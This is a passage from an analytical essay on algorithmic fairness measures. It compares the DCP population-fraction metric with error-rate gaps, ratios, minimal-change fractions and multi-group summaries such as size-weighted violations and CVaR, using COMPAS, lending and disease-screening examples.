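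If the coins land exactly as often as the labels imply, 10 people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. DCP, which Hedden does not calculate, is 11.9%, nearly as high as it is for COMPAS. But the program used the only relevant fact about each person, and it did not treat 12% of them unfairly.

Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. The example rules out 10 of the paper's 11 statistical criteria as necessary conditions. The exception is calibration within groups, under which a risk score of 70%, for instance, means a 70% chance of the outcome in every group. Hedden does not claim that rooms are like races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's opportunities, and accepts that unequal rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness. The example suggests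 why, since random assignment can occasionally produce two such different rooms of 20 people but would almost never do so with thousands in each. A large gap between large groups therefore has some cause other than chance, though the cause may lie outside the classifier.

The law professor Hellman (2020) disagrees with this view. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that error rates matter because fairness usually concerns actions. Knowing that a score is equally accurate for two groups helps us decide what to believe about a person, but what we should do also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. Hellman does not consider such a difference unfair in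 itself, but sees it as a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice.

Hellman's argument only partly supports gaps and DCP. If one group's false positive and false negative rates are 10% and 20%, and another's are 20% and 40%, the ratio of the two rates is the same in both groups, but every gap and DCP are above zero. The ratio also differs between groups in the lending example (1.33 and 0.19) and the coin example (3 and 1), so a difference in ratios can raise suspicion where there is no unfairness. Hellman proposes making predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other facts to rely on. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

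### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-treated group's position gets worse. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give this as a reason to report each group's rates alongside any change in the gap. In the table of COMPAS data, "levelled down" means that 318 more white defendants without a new arrest receive a higher-risk rating, and "levelled up" means that 384 fewer Black defendants without a new arrest receive one.

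| | Actual | Levelled down | Levelled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black false positive rate | 44.9% | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| White false positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Gap in false positive rates (points) | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap in selection rates (points) | 24.0 | 11.1 | 13.6 |
| DCP | 12.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Error rate | 34.9% | 40.1% | 28.7% |

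Levelling down helps nobody, yet it improves every measure of unfairness in the table. It improves DCP and the gap and ratio of false positive rates as much as levelling up does, and it improves the selection-rate gap more. The DCP that remains after either change comes from the false negative rates, which neither change affects.

Sabato and Yom-Tov's discrepancy is a weighted average of DCP and the error rate. With equal weights, it falls from 23.7% to 22.2% when the classifier is levelled down, because DCP falls by more than the error rate rises. It would rise only if DCP had a weight below about 0.39. The welfare measure of Heidari and colleagues does get worse, because 318 people lose a benefit and nobody gains one.

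### The standing of the baseline

Sabato and Yom-Tov write that practitioners can use DCP to find the size of the "unfairly-treated population", and explain that they mean people treated differently from the baseline. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the baseline is how people ought to be treated. DCP selects the baseline that makes the deviating fraction as small as possible, which is no reason to think people ought to be treated that way.

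In the lending example, the baseline combines B's false positive rate of 11.1% with A's false negative rate of 25%. No rule using the lender's information could achieve both in either group. To reduce A's false positive rate to 11.1%, the lender would have to accept two thirds of A's high-risk applicants, and the false negative rate would rise to 75%. In B, the actual false negative rate of 57.1% is already the lowest possible at that false positive rate. The 270 people who deviate from the baseline therefore did not miss out on a treatment that the lender could have given everyone.

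It is also impossible to identify the 270 people. The lender rejected 200 repayers in A, and the 270 include 150 of them, but all 200 had the same risk and received the same treatment, so nothing distinguishes the 150 from the other 50. The COMPAS figure has the same limitation. The roughly 265 white defendants it counts as deviating benefited from their low-risk ratings.

The deviating people can even be people the classifier treated correctly. Suppose group A were four times as large, with the same rates. Among repayers, explaining B's low false positive rate as a departure from A's would then take 480 people, while explaining A's rate as a departure from B's would take 600. The baseline would therefore switch to A's rate. The 480 deviating repayers would all be members of B whose loans were correctly approved, even though the lender treated each applicant exactly as before.

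Sabato and Yom-Tov do not always give the number a moral meaning. In an analysis of cancer deaths in different US states, they suggest that a high value may reflect people with an unusual form of the disease or differences in health care. They also advise users to check that equalized odds suits the application. Concluding from a deviating fraction that people were treated unfairly requires a separate argument.

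### Warning signs and the choice of criterion

A measure can still be useful even if it only shows where to look for unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which comparing error rates would help. A bank scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if most Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many who would repay. A false positive rate close to 100% for Black applicants would reveal this problem even though the scores are calibrated.

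An auditor who finds such a gap can check whether the bank ignored useful information, whether it applied the same threshold to everyone and whether the true labels are reliable. Even as a warning sign, a rate comparison is unreliable. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the four-fifths rule as a crude test of selection rates that will often flag the wrong practices and miss others that need scrutiny. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people. On this view, an auditor also has to study the organization that uses the algorithm.

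Another reply is that the lending and coin examples are objections to equalized odds as a standard of fairness, so they count against any measure of departures from it. They do not show that a population fraction is a bad way to measure departures from some other standard. The mixture behind DCP also works for other criteria, such as requiring that people with the same rating be equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their group. The lending example meets the equivalent condition exactly, since in both groups 60% of rejected applicants and 20% of accepted ones would default.

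COMPAS comes much closer to meeting this criterion than to meeting equalized odds. Rudas and Zwick's formula gives the number of people to remove, with the rating replacing the true label and the arrest replacing the prediction. Among defendants rated higher risk, the odds ratio is (1,369 × 349)/(805 × 505), or 1.175, so the number to remove is 349 × (1 − 1/1.175), or about 52. Among those rated low risk, the odds ratio is (532 × 1,139)/(990 × 461), or 1.328, so the number to remove is about 131. The total is 3.0% of the 6,150 defendants, compared with 12.5% under equalized odds.

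## Rare outcomes and the link between a gap and a population fraction

Whichever criterion an auditor chooses, the result also depends on the scale of the measure. Scale matters most when rates are close to 0% or 100%, as in screening for a rare disease or lending by a bank that approves almost every applicant.

### Differences and ratios at low rates

Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest customers in one group and 2% in another, while a much cruder filter wrongly blocks 50% and 51%. The gap is one percentage point for both filters, so it doesn't reflect how much the relative risks differ. Honest customers in the worse-off group are twice as likely to be blocked as those in the other group under the first filter, but only 2% more likely under the second.

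A ratio can show a large relative difference between groups even when the gap is small, but its value depends on which outcome one counts. If a lender rejects 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of rejection rates is 2, but the ratio of approval rates (98% to 99%) is 0.99. The four-fifths rule uses the favourable outcome, so this lender passes easily. A lender that approves only 1% of one group and 2% of the other has a ratio of 0.5 and fails, although the gap is also one percentage point.

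Relabelling the outcomes can even reverse a ranking. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) gives a medical example in which the relative risk of an outcome is 0.778 for men and 0.667 for women, so the exposure seems to affect women more. For the opposite outcome, the relative risk is 3.00 for men and 1.14 for women, so the exposure seems to affect men more. These figures correspond to a risk of the first outcome of 70% with the exposure and 90% without it for men, and 20% with it and 30% without it for women.

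The same percentages could describe two hiring tools, the first selecting 70% of one group and 90% of another, and the second selecting 20% and 30%. The second tool is more unequal by the ratio of selection rates (0.67 against 0.78 for the first), but the first is more unequal by the ratio of rejection rates (3.00 against 1.14 for the second). The gap is 20 points for the first tool and 10 for the second, whether one counts selections or rejections.

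Ratios also have no upper limit. Error rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 give a ratio of 100 and a gap of just under one percentage point. If the lower rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. Dividing the lower rate by the higher keeps the value between 0 and 1, but swapping the outcome labels still changes it. Swapping the labels only turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, but the odds ratio can be arbitrarily large.

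### Counting the living or the dead

Medical statisticians faced the relabelling problem decades ago. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, describes a solution that Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published in 1958. Sheps argued that the right denominator depends on the direction of the effect. A vaccine acts on people who would otherwise fall ill, so one should count the share of those cases that it prevents. Smoking acts on people who would otherwise survive, so one should count the share of them that it kills. If p is the risk of death without the exposure and q the risk with it, the two formulas are

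share of deaths prevented = 1 − q/p, if the exposure lowers the risk

share of survivors harmed = 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p), if the exposure raises the risk

These can be read as shares of people only if the exposure never has the opposite effect on anyone, for example if the vaccine gives nobody the disease. The value always lies between 0 and 1, and swapping death and survival leaves it unchanged.

If p is the baseline's error rate and q is a group's rate, these two formulas are the branches of η, the deviating share behind DCP. Huitfeldt reports that researchers have repeatedly rediscovered Sheps's insight, and that the entomologist W. S. Abbott had already used the formula for harmful exposures in 1925 to measure the effect of insect sprays. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) supports a "switch relative risk", whose denominator depends on the direction of the effect.

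The medical formula uses the risk without treatment as its baseline, but a comparison of two groups of patients has no natural baseline, because neither group is the untreated version of the other. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of the patients in one group and 40% in the other. We can say that the worse-off group loses a quarter of the correct diagnoses it would have had at the other group's rate (1 − 0.60/0.80), or that the better-off group avoids half of the missed diagnoses it would have had at the other group's rate (1 − 0.20/0.40). DCP uses whichever description involves fewer people. When the groups are equally large and errors are uncommon, that is the description with the smaller percentage.

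DCP also applies the percentage to more people than Sheps did. At the white false positive rate, about 1,374 of the 1,795 Black COMPAS defendants without a new arrest would have been rated low-risk, but only 990 were. Sheps's measure is the remaining 384 as a share of the 1,374, which is 27.95%. DCP takes 27.95% of all 1,795, which gives the 502 deviating defendants found earlier.

### DCP for two groups is a weighted gap

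With two groups, the formula for DCP is short enough to compare directly with a gap. For one true label, let A be the mass of the group with the lower error rate, a, and B the mass of the group with the higher rate, b. The best baseline is either a or b.

If the baseline is a, the group with the higher rate deviates. Its deviating share is 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a), which equals (b − a)/(1 − a). If the baseline is b, the group with the lower rate deviates, and its share is 1 − a/b, or (b − a)/b. Multiplying each share by the group's mass and taking the smaller result gives

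DCP for one true label = the smaller of B(b − a)/(1 − a) and A(b − a)/b

Both expressions contain the gap, b − a, so DCP for two groups is a weighted sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Each weight is the smaller of B/(1 − a) and A/b. For COMPAS, the weights are 0.381 for the false positive gap of 21.4 points and 0.218 for the false negative gap of 19.7 points. The products are 8.2% and 4.3%, which add up to the DCP of 12.5%.

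The weights depend on the rates as well as the masses. The table shows the effect when everyone has the same true label and each group is half of the population.

| Error rates | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates | Ratio of correct rates | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.51% |
| 50% and 51% | 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98% |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.51% |
| 0.01% and 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50% |
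| 20% and 40% | 20 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 12.50% |

The gap between rates of 1% and 2% is the same as the gap between 50% and 51%, although 2% is double 1%. Someone who objects to gaps for this reason should object even more to DCP, which is about half as large for the first pair as for the second. Near 50%, about half of the people who deviate would have received the same label from the baseline, so more people have to deviate to produce a difference of one point.

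In the COMPAS data, too, DCP follows the difference between rates rather than their ratio. Raising the cut-off to 8 narrows the gap in false positive rates but increases their ratio, and the part of DCP that comes from defendants without a new arrest falls from 8.2% to about 3.4%.

With two groups, DCP never exceeds the larger of the two gaps. If it did, at least one true label's weight would exceed that label's combined mass, A + B. Then B would be more than (1 − a)(A + B), and A more than b(A + B). Adding these inequalities gives A + B > (1 − a + b)(A + B), which is impossible because b is at least a. Small gaps in both error rates therefore guarantee a small DCP, but DCP can be small even when a gap is large.

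### The smallest number of predictions to change

A gap has a simpler interpretation as a population fraction. The minimal-change fraction is the smallest share of the population whose predictions would have to change for the groups' rates to be equal. To bring two groups to a common rate t between a and b, one has to change

A(t − a) + B(b − t)

as a share of the population. This expression is a straight line in t, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Moving everything to b costs A(b − a), and moving everything to a costs B(b − a). For each true label, then,

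minimal-change fraction = the smaller of A and B, multiplied by the gap

Among COMPAS defendants without a new arrest, white defendants are the smaller group, with a mass of 0.242. Multiplying that by the gap for this outcome gives 5.2%. White defendants are also the smaller group among those with a new arrest, with a mass of 0.157, and the same calculation gives 3.1%. The total is 8.3%, or about 509 of the 6,150 defendants.

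The smallest change that equalizes the rates is less desirable than a larger one that only corrects mistakes. The smallest change would move 509 white defendants from low to higher risk. About 318 of the new ratings would be wrong and about 191 right, so the error rate would rise from 34.9% to 37.0%. The larger change would give low-risk ratings to 384 Black defendants without a new arrest and higher-risk ratings to 191 white defendants with one. It would change 575 predictions, or 9.3%, and reduce the error rate to 25.6%. The minimal-change fraction measures distance from equal rates and, like DCP, does not measure whether the changes help anyone.

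The minimal-change fraction never exceeds DCP and is often smaller. Replacing the predictions of the people who deviate from DCP's baseline with draws from that baseline gives every group the baseline's rates, and only those people can receive a new label. For two groups, the bound also follows from the formulas, because dividing a mass by 1 − a or by b cannot make it smaller.

DCP is at most twice the minimal-change fraction when the two groups have equal mass, but it can be many times larger when they don't. In the earlier example, one group makes up 90% of the population and has a 10% false positive rate, while the other makes up 10% and has a 5% rate. DCP is then 4.7%, and the minimal-change fraction is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

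That example counted against the claim that if an auditor's data are within ε of the truth, the DCP computed from them will be within ε of its true value. The claim does hold for the minimal-change fraction when the mistakes are in the recorded predictions. If the auditor has the wrong prediction for 0.5% of people, one way to equalize the rates in the auditor's data is to correct those records and then make the changes that equalize the true rates. The fraction computed from the auditor's data is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points above the true fraction. The same argument works in reverse, so the two fractions differ by at most 0.5 points.

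Researchers who study residential segregation interpret their index of dissimilarity in the same way. With two neighbourhoods, the index is the share of one group living in a given neighbourhood minus the share of the other group living there. It equals the share of either group that would have to move, with the other group staying put, for both to have the same split between the neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods are predicted labels, the index is the gap. The false positive gap of 21.4 points means that, among defendants without a new arrest, 21.4% of the white defendants would need a different rating to match the Black rate, or 21.4% of the Black defendants to match the white rate.

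With more than two neighbourhoods, the index is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. The same method also gives the minimal-change fraction for classifiers with several labels. In the earlier heart-attack example, the two groups differ by 10 points in both stroke and anxiety diagnoses, so the index is 10%. Each group is half of the patients, so the minimal-change fraction is 5%, while DCP is 10%. For two groups, the calculation is exact and needs no search for a baseline.

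A gap multiplied by a mass is thus a fraction of the population, lies between 0 and 1, and is zero only when the rates are equal. Sabato and colleagues write that difference-based measures lack a clear meaning of this kind. They are right about an unweighted sum of gaps, but weighting each gap by the smaller mass turns it into a fraction of the population.

### A rare disease misdiagnosed twice as often

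The two-group formula can test Sabato and Yom-Tov's claim that DCP would be high in this situation. A wrong diagnosis could be a false alarm or a missed case, so the claim needs two tests. Both use two groups of equal size in which 1% of people have the disease.

| Kind of mistake | Rates in the two groups | Gap (points) | Ratio | Minimal-change fraction | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people diagnosed as ill | 1% and 2% | 1 | 2 | 0.495% | 0.500% |
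| Patients missed | 20% and 40% | 20 | 2 | 0.100% | 0.125% |

Neither DCP is high. For the missed patients, each group's mass is 0.005, so the formula gives 0.005 × 0.20/0.80, or 0.125%. In a country of 10 million people, 100,000 would have the disease, and the classifier would miss 10,000 patients in one group and 20,000 in the other. The DCP would correspond to 12,500 people.

The claim for missed patients still fails with different rates. If b is twice a and b is the baseline, half of the lower-rate group's patients deviate. With equal groups, that is a quarter of all patients, so DCP cannot exceed 0.25% at a prevalence of 1%. Even a classifier that finds every patient in one group and none in the other would have a DCP of only 0.5%.

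False alarms can produce a high DCP. If the classifier wrongly diagnoses 30% of healthy people in one group and 60% in the other, DCP is about 21%. It is this high because healthy people are numerous and the classifier wrongly diagnoses nearly half of them, and a doubled error rate would not be enough on its own.

The accompanying claim that gaps are near zero when labels are unbalanced is only partly right. Gaps in selection rates are near zero if the classifier seldom predicts the disease, and gaps in false positive rates usually are too, since a good classifier raises few false alarms. But the gap in false negative rates can stay large, because those rates are calculated only among people who have the disease. If the prevalence falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000 and the classifier still misses 20% of patients in one group and 40% in the other, the gap stays at 20 points, while the contribution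 of missed patients to DCP falls from 0.125% to 0.00125%.

An auditor who adds the two gaps, as Sabato and colleagues did in 2022, gets 21 points in the example above. This sum does not get close to zero just because the disease is rare. The classifier would also have to find nearly all patients in both groups, or miss them equally often in both.

DCP can change when only the masses change. For example, Barenstein found surplus reoffenders in the COMPAS file. Removing about 31% of the reoffenders from every cell of the table for Black and white defendants leaves all error rates and gaps unchanged but raises DCP from 12.5% to 13.0%, because defendants without a new arrest become a larger share of the population. This assumes that the surplus records are spread evenly across races and ratings, so 13.0% illustrates the effect and is not a corrected value for COMPAS.

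### The error rate as an upper limit

DCP is small for rare diseases because it can never exceed the error rate, which is its value when the baseline is a perfect classifier. A program that tells everybody they are healthy has an error rate equal to the prevalence of the disease, so any classifier that is at least as accurate has a DCP no higher than the prevalence. For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, such a classifier's DCP is at most 0.1%, however unequally it treats the groups. The objection that absolute differences are close to zero for every reasonable classifier also applies to DCP, if "reasonable" means at least as accurate as calling everybody healthy.

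That meaning is narrow, since a useful screening test can make more mistakes than the all-healthy program. Combining the two disparities in the table above gives an error rate of 1.8%, while the all-healthy program's error rate equals the prevalence, 1%. The total DCP is 0.625%, and four fifths of it comes from false alarms, so a high DCP for such a test mostly reflects its results for healthy people.

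The published results fall within the limit. Sabato and Yom-Tov report exact values for six combinations of a binary classifier and a protected attribute. Adult is the census dataset on incomes, and the weighted classifiers give positive labels extra weight.

| Dataset and classifier | Protected attribute | Error rate | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, nearest neighbour | Sex | 16.18% | 5.10% |
| Adult, nearest neighbour | Race | 16.18% | 4.79% |
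| Adult, weighted nearest neighbour | Sex | 17.33% | 7.49% |
| Adult, weighted nearest neighbour | Race | 17.33% | 6.00% |
| COMPAS data, logistic regression | Race | 33.93% | 10.44% |
| COMPAS data, weighted logistic regression | Race | 33.98% | 10.91% |

In the 2025 paper by Sabato and colleagues, the lower bound on DCP does not exceed the error rate for any of the 49 classifiers trained on census records.

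The same results show how the limit affects comparisons. A decision tree with six labels has an error rate of 0.87% and a DCP of 0.86%, so almost all its mistakes count as departures from common treatment. A nearest-neighbour classifier with three labels has an error rate of 24.61% and a DCP between 6.16% and 8.81%, so at least 64% of its mistakes fit a common pattern. The tree is much fairer by DCP, but an auditor who asks how evenly each classifier distributes its mistakes would favour the nearest-neighbour classifier.

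For three-label trees with error rates of 1.85% and 1.96%, DCP equals the error rate to two decimal places. Exact equality is possible only if no kind of mistake occurs in every state. If some kind did, a baseline that made that mistake at its lowest observed rate would account for some of the errors, and DCP would be below the error rate.

### Dividing by the prevalence

When Sabato and Yom-Tov plot results for different cancers, they divide both DCP and error by how common each cancer is, so that the cancers are comparable. Their minimum of 35% for a classifier that looks for stomach cancer patients is therefore relative to the number of patients. Sabato and colleagues noted in 2022 that cancer rates can be as low as about one in a million. At that rate, 35% of the number of patients would be about one person in three million. Without this division, the curves would be too close to zero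 to compare.

Dividing by the prevalence is sensible, but the result is no longer a fraction of the population and has no upper limit. With false positive rates of 1% and 2% in two groups of equal size, DCP divided by prevalence is about 0.5 if 1% of people are ill and about 5 if 0.1% are. Sabato and Yom-Tov find the same fault in ratios.

Dividing each of the two parts of DCP by the mass of its own true label avoids this. In the rare-disease example, 12.5% of patients and 0.5% of healthy people deviate from the baseline. Each figure can be at most 50%. If the baseline is always right, the people who deviate are those the classifier mislabels, and if it is always wrong, they are those the classifier labels correctly. These two shares add up to 100%, so one of them must be 50% or less.

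### People affected and severity

The separate figures of 12.5% and 0.5%, like the conditional gaps of 20 points and 1 point, describe how strongly a disparity affects the people with a given true label. The original DCP instead measures how many people the disparity affects. It is four times as large for the false alarms as for the missed patients because there are 99 healthy people for every patient.

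Which of these matters more depends on the decision. A health service that pays for unnecessary follow-up tests needs to know how many people have them. A patient deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs the false negative rate for their own group, and an auditor comparing patients across groups needs the gap. DCP and the minimal-change fraction give an unnecessary test and a missed cancer the same weight, so an auditor who thinks a missed cancer is worse has to weight the two errors differently.

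Readers cannot recover the gaps if an auditor publishes only DCP. A DCP of 0.125% could come from a classifier that misses 20% of patients in one group and 40% in the other when 1% of people are ill. It could also come from false positive rates of 1% and about 1.25% in a population where almost everybody is healthy. If the auditor publishes each group's error rates and masses, readers can calculate the gaps, the minimal-change fraction and DCP.

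## Combining several rates and groups of unequal size

An audit that measures false positive and false negative rates in fifty states produces a hundred error rates, and anyone who wants to rank classifiers or set a threshold has to reduce them to one number. The auditor must decide how to combine the two types of rate and how to combine the groups. Both decisions determine how much each person's treatment counts, so they are value judgements, even if the auditor accepts a software default.

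### Two error rates, one number

Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 70% in one group, and 20% and 80% in another. The gap in false positive rates is +10 points and the gap in true positive rates is −10 points, which gives a signed average of zero. But the classifier mislabels 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. A signed average measures whether one group receives the positive label more often than the other at the same true label, so it can miss a difference in accuracy.

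Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, but the auditor still has to choose between the average and the maximum of the gaps. Gaps of 20 and 0 points have the same average as gaps of 10 and 10, so an auditor who uses the average accepts that equality in one rate can make up for inequality in the other. The maximum is the same for gaps of 20 and 0 as for 20 and 20, so closing the smaller gap doesn't improve the score. Both methods also give the two error rates equal weight even if 99% of people are truly negative, whereas DCP and the minimal-change fraction weight each true label by the number of people who have it.

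### Many groups, one number

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call a formula that summarizes many groups' rates a "meta-metric". The meta-metrics they found in papers and software include the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, the largest and average distances from the mean, and the generalized entropy index.

A constructed example shows how much the choice matters. A disease is equally common in three groups that make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the population, so 100,000 patients divide into 90,000, 8,000 and 2,000. Of the patients in these groups, the screening test Narrow misses 10%, 10% and 50%, and the test Wide misses 10%, 20% and 20%. The table includes two rules explained below, the size-weighted violation and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The last three rows are percentages of all patients, and the other rows are in percentage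 points, apart from the ratio.

| Rule | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest | 40 | 10 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 5 | 2 |
| Sum of gaps over all pairs of groups | 80 | 20 |
| Average distance from the unweighted mean | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | 39.2 | 9.0 |
| CVaR, worst-treated 10% | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Largest size-weighted violation | 0.78% | 0.90% |
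| Minimal-change fraction | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| DCP | 0.89% | 1.11% |

For Narrow, the best baseline is a false negative rate of 10%. Only the smallest group deviates from it, and its deviating share is 1 − 0.50/0.90, or 44.4%. That group makes up 2% of patients, so only 0.89% of all patients deviate, although the test has a gap of 40 points.

Narrow is more unfair under the first five rules, and Wide is more unfair under the last four. If every group had a false negative rate of 10%, Narrow would miss 800 fewer patients, all from a group of 2,000, and Wide would miss 1,000 fewer, from among 10,000 people. The two sets of rules differ on whether it is worse to harm more people or to severely harm the chances of fewer people.

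The difference between the highest and lowest rates ignores every group in between. If Narrow also missed half of the patients in the middle group, it would miss 3,200 more people and DCP would rise to 4.4% of patients, but the difference would still be 40 points. The difference also tends to grow with the number of groups by chance alone. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calculates that, when groups do not really differ, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is about 2.25 times as large with six groups as with two.

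Sums also grow with the number of groups. If 49 of 50 states have the same rate and the other state's rate differs by 40 points, the gaps between all pairs add up to 1,960 points, compared with 80 points for Narrow's three groups. Averaging over the 1,225 pairs gives 1.6 points, which makes the disparity look trivial.

Comparing each group with the overall rate avoids pairs but favours large groups, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. If a group has share w of the people concerned, then

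group's rate − overall rate = (1 − w) × (group's rate − everyone else's rate)

The rate for a group with 90% of the people can therefore never be more than 10 points from the overall rate. Suppose a test missed 50% of the patients in this group and 10% in the two smaller groups. The overall miss rate would be 46%, which is 4 points from the large group's rate and 36 points from the small groups' rate, even though the test serves the large group worse.

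### Weighting each violation by size

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that an auditor can choose groups that hide a disparity. In its example, race and sex are independent, each divides the population in half, and a classifier selects only Black men and white women. The classifier selects half of each sex and half of each race, but every Black man and no Black woman. If true labels are also random, DCP is zero for groups defined by race or sex alone and 50% for the four groups defined by both.

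Kearns and colleagues therefore check many overlapping groups, which a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. For each group they calculate

size-weighted violation = group's mass × |group's rate − overall rate|

For selection rates, the mass is the group's share of the population. For false positive rates, it is the share of the population that belongs to the group and is truly negative. A classifier passes if no group's violation exceeds a chosen tolerance. (The table uses each group's share of patients as its mass.)

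They weight groups by size for a statistical reason. Any imperfect classifier mislabels some people, so an auditor who may pick any group can pick those people and will always find a violation. Restricting the groups to simple definitions prevents this, and weighting by size keeps a handful of people from deciding the result. With both, one sufficiently large sample gives accurate estimates for all the groups at once. Khani et al. (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, prove that nobody can estimate the largest discrepancy if all groups have equal weight, but that certain weights that vary between groups allow an efficient estimate.

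Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst group is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. This problem is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used such methods to train classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by 18 protected attributes.

The weight can make a serious disparity look small. A group's violation in selection rates is w(1 − w) times the gap between its rate and everyone else's, which follows from the formula for the overall rate. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the violation is at most 0.0196, so the classifier passes at a tolerance of 0.02 even if it rejects all of the group's members and selects everyone else. Kearns and colleagues accept that their definition lets an auditor ignore a group if either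 the group or the rest of the population is small.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by group size discounts the minorities who most need protection. In their example, a classifier gives the positive label to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The size-weighted violation is 0.175 if the groups are equally large, 0.063 if the minority is a tenth of the population and 0.007 if it is a hundredth. They propose differential fairness, which is calculated by dividing the highest group rate by the lowest for each predicted label and taking the logarithm of the larger ratio. Here the value is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, whatever the size of the minority. Swapping the labels does not change the value, but it has no upper limit. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) points out that it also depends only on the best and worst groups.

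Size weighting can also hide a disparity that affects many people if they are spread across many small groups. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) considers a population with one group of 1% and 990 groups of 0.1% each. If a classifier selected everyone in half of the small groups and no one in the other half, each small group would be about 50 points from the overall selection rate, but its size-weighted violation would be only 0.05 points. An auditor would notice the problem only by also checking larger groups that combine the small ones. The paper's alternative limits the share of people who may belong to groups more than a given distance from the overall rate, which keeps size and severity separate. For Narrow, 2% of patients belong to a group more than 10 points away.

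### Averaging over the worst-treated share

Conditional value-at-risk comes from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. *Fairness risk measures* (2019) proposed training classifiers to minimize it across groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, use it for audits. They give each group a weight w_g, which may be its share of the population or any other set of weights adding up to 1, and calculate the distance Δ_g between the group's rate and the weighted average. Then

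CVaR = [1/(1 − α)] × the largest possible Σ w_g Δ_g

where the sum runs over any set of groups whose weights add up to no more than 1 − α. With population weights and α = 0.9, the set for Narrow contains the two smaller groups, so CVaR is (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 39.2)/0.1, or 8.5 points. Raising α to 0.98 leaves only the smallest group and gives 39.2 points, the largest distance. Lowering it to 0 includes everybody and gives 1.6 points. The auditor's choice of α therefore determines how far the treatment of larger groups can dilute that of a small one.

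Accepting this dilution reduces the amount of data an audit needs. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define 1,048,576 groups, and any of them could be the only one the classifier treats differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, when the groups are equally common, a reliable test of whether the largest distance is zero or at least ε needs a number of people proportional to the number of groups. For CVaR, with ε and α fixed, the number of people needed grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups, which is 1,024 in this example. These figures leave out constant factors, so they describe how the required sample grows rather than its actual size.

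The test needs fewer people because it estimates the weighted variance of the groups' rates, which does not require a precise estimate of each rate. A group can contribute to the variance estimate with only two people sampled from it. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample and every weight is small enough, the number of people needed does not depend on the number of groups.

The guarantee requires that no group's weight exceed 1 − α. With population weights, the 90% group in the screening example would limit α to 0.1, and Narrow's CVaR would then be only 0.9 points. The test therefore suits populations with many small groups better than those with one dominant group. It also distinguishes only between a CVaR of zero and one of at least ε. Since CVaR never exceeds the largest distance, a violation by CVaR is also a violation by the largest distance, but a pass does not show that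 the classifier treats every small group well.

### A ceiling on DCP

DCP has a limit that depends on the sizes of the groups. For any true label, an auditor can use the largest group's rate as the baseline. Nobody in that group then deviates, and at most everyone else with that label does. The best baseline can only do better, so the contribution of that label is no more than its total mass minus the mass of its largest group. Adding up the labels gives

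DCP ≤ 1 − Σ_y (mass of the largest group with true label y)

If one group is the largest for every label and makes up 90% of the population, DCP cannot exceed 10%. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants are the larger group for both labels, with masses of 0.292 and 0.309, so the ceiling is 39.9%. The actual DCP of 12.5% is a little under a third of that. (With two labels DCP can never exceed 50% in any case, so the ceiling matters most when one group forms a majority.)

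This complicates comparisons between populations. Suppose that everywhere a test is used, it misses 10% of the patients in one group and 50% in the other, and only the smaller group's share varies.

| Share of patients in the group with the 50% rate | Gap (points) | DCP, as a share of patients | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 13.3% | 30% |
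| 50% | 40 | 22.2% | 50% |

The last population has 25 times the DCP of the first, although patients in the same group have the same chance of a missed diagnosis in every population. A regulator who allowed a DCP of up to 5% would accept any classifier in a region where 96% of people with each true label belong to one group. DCP could also fall simply because members of the minority moved away.

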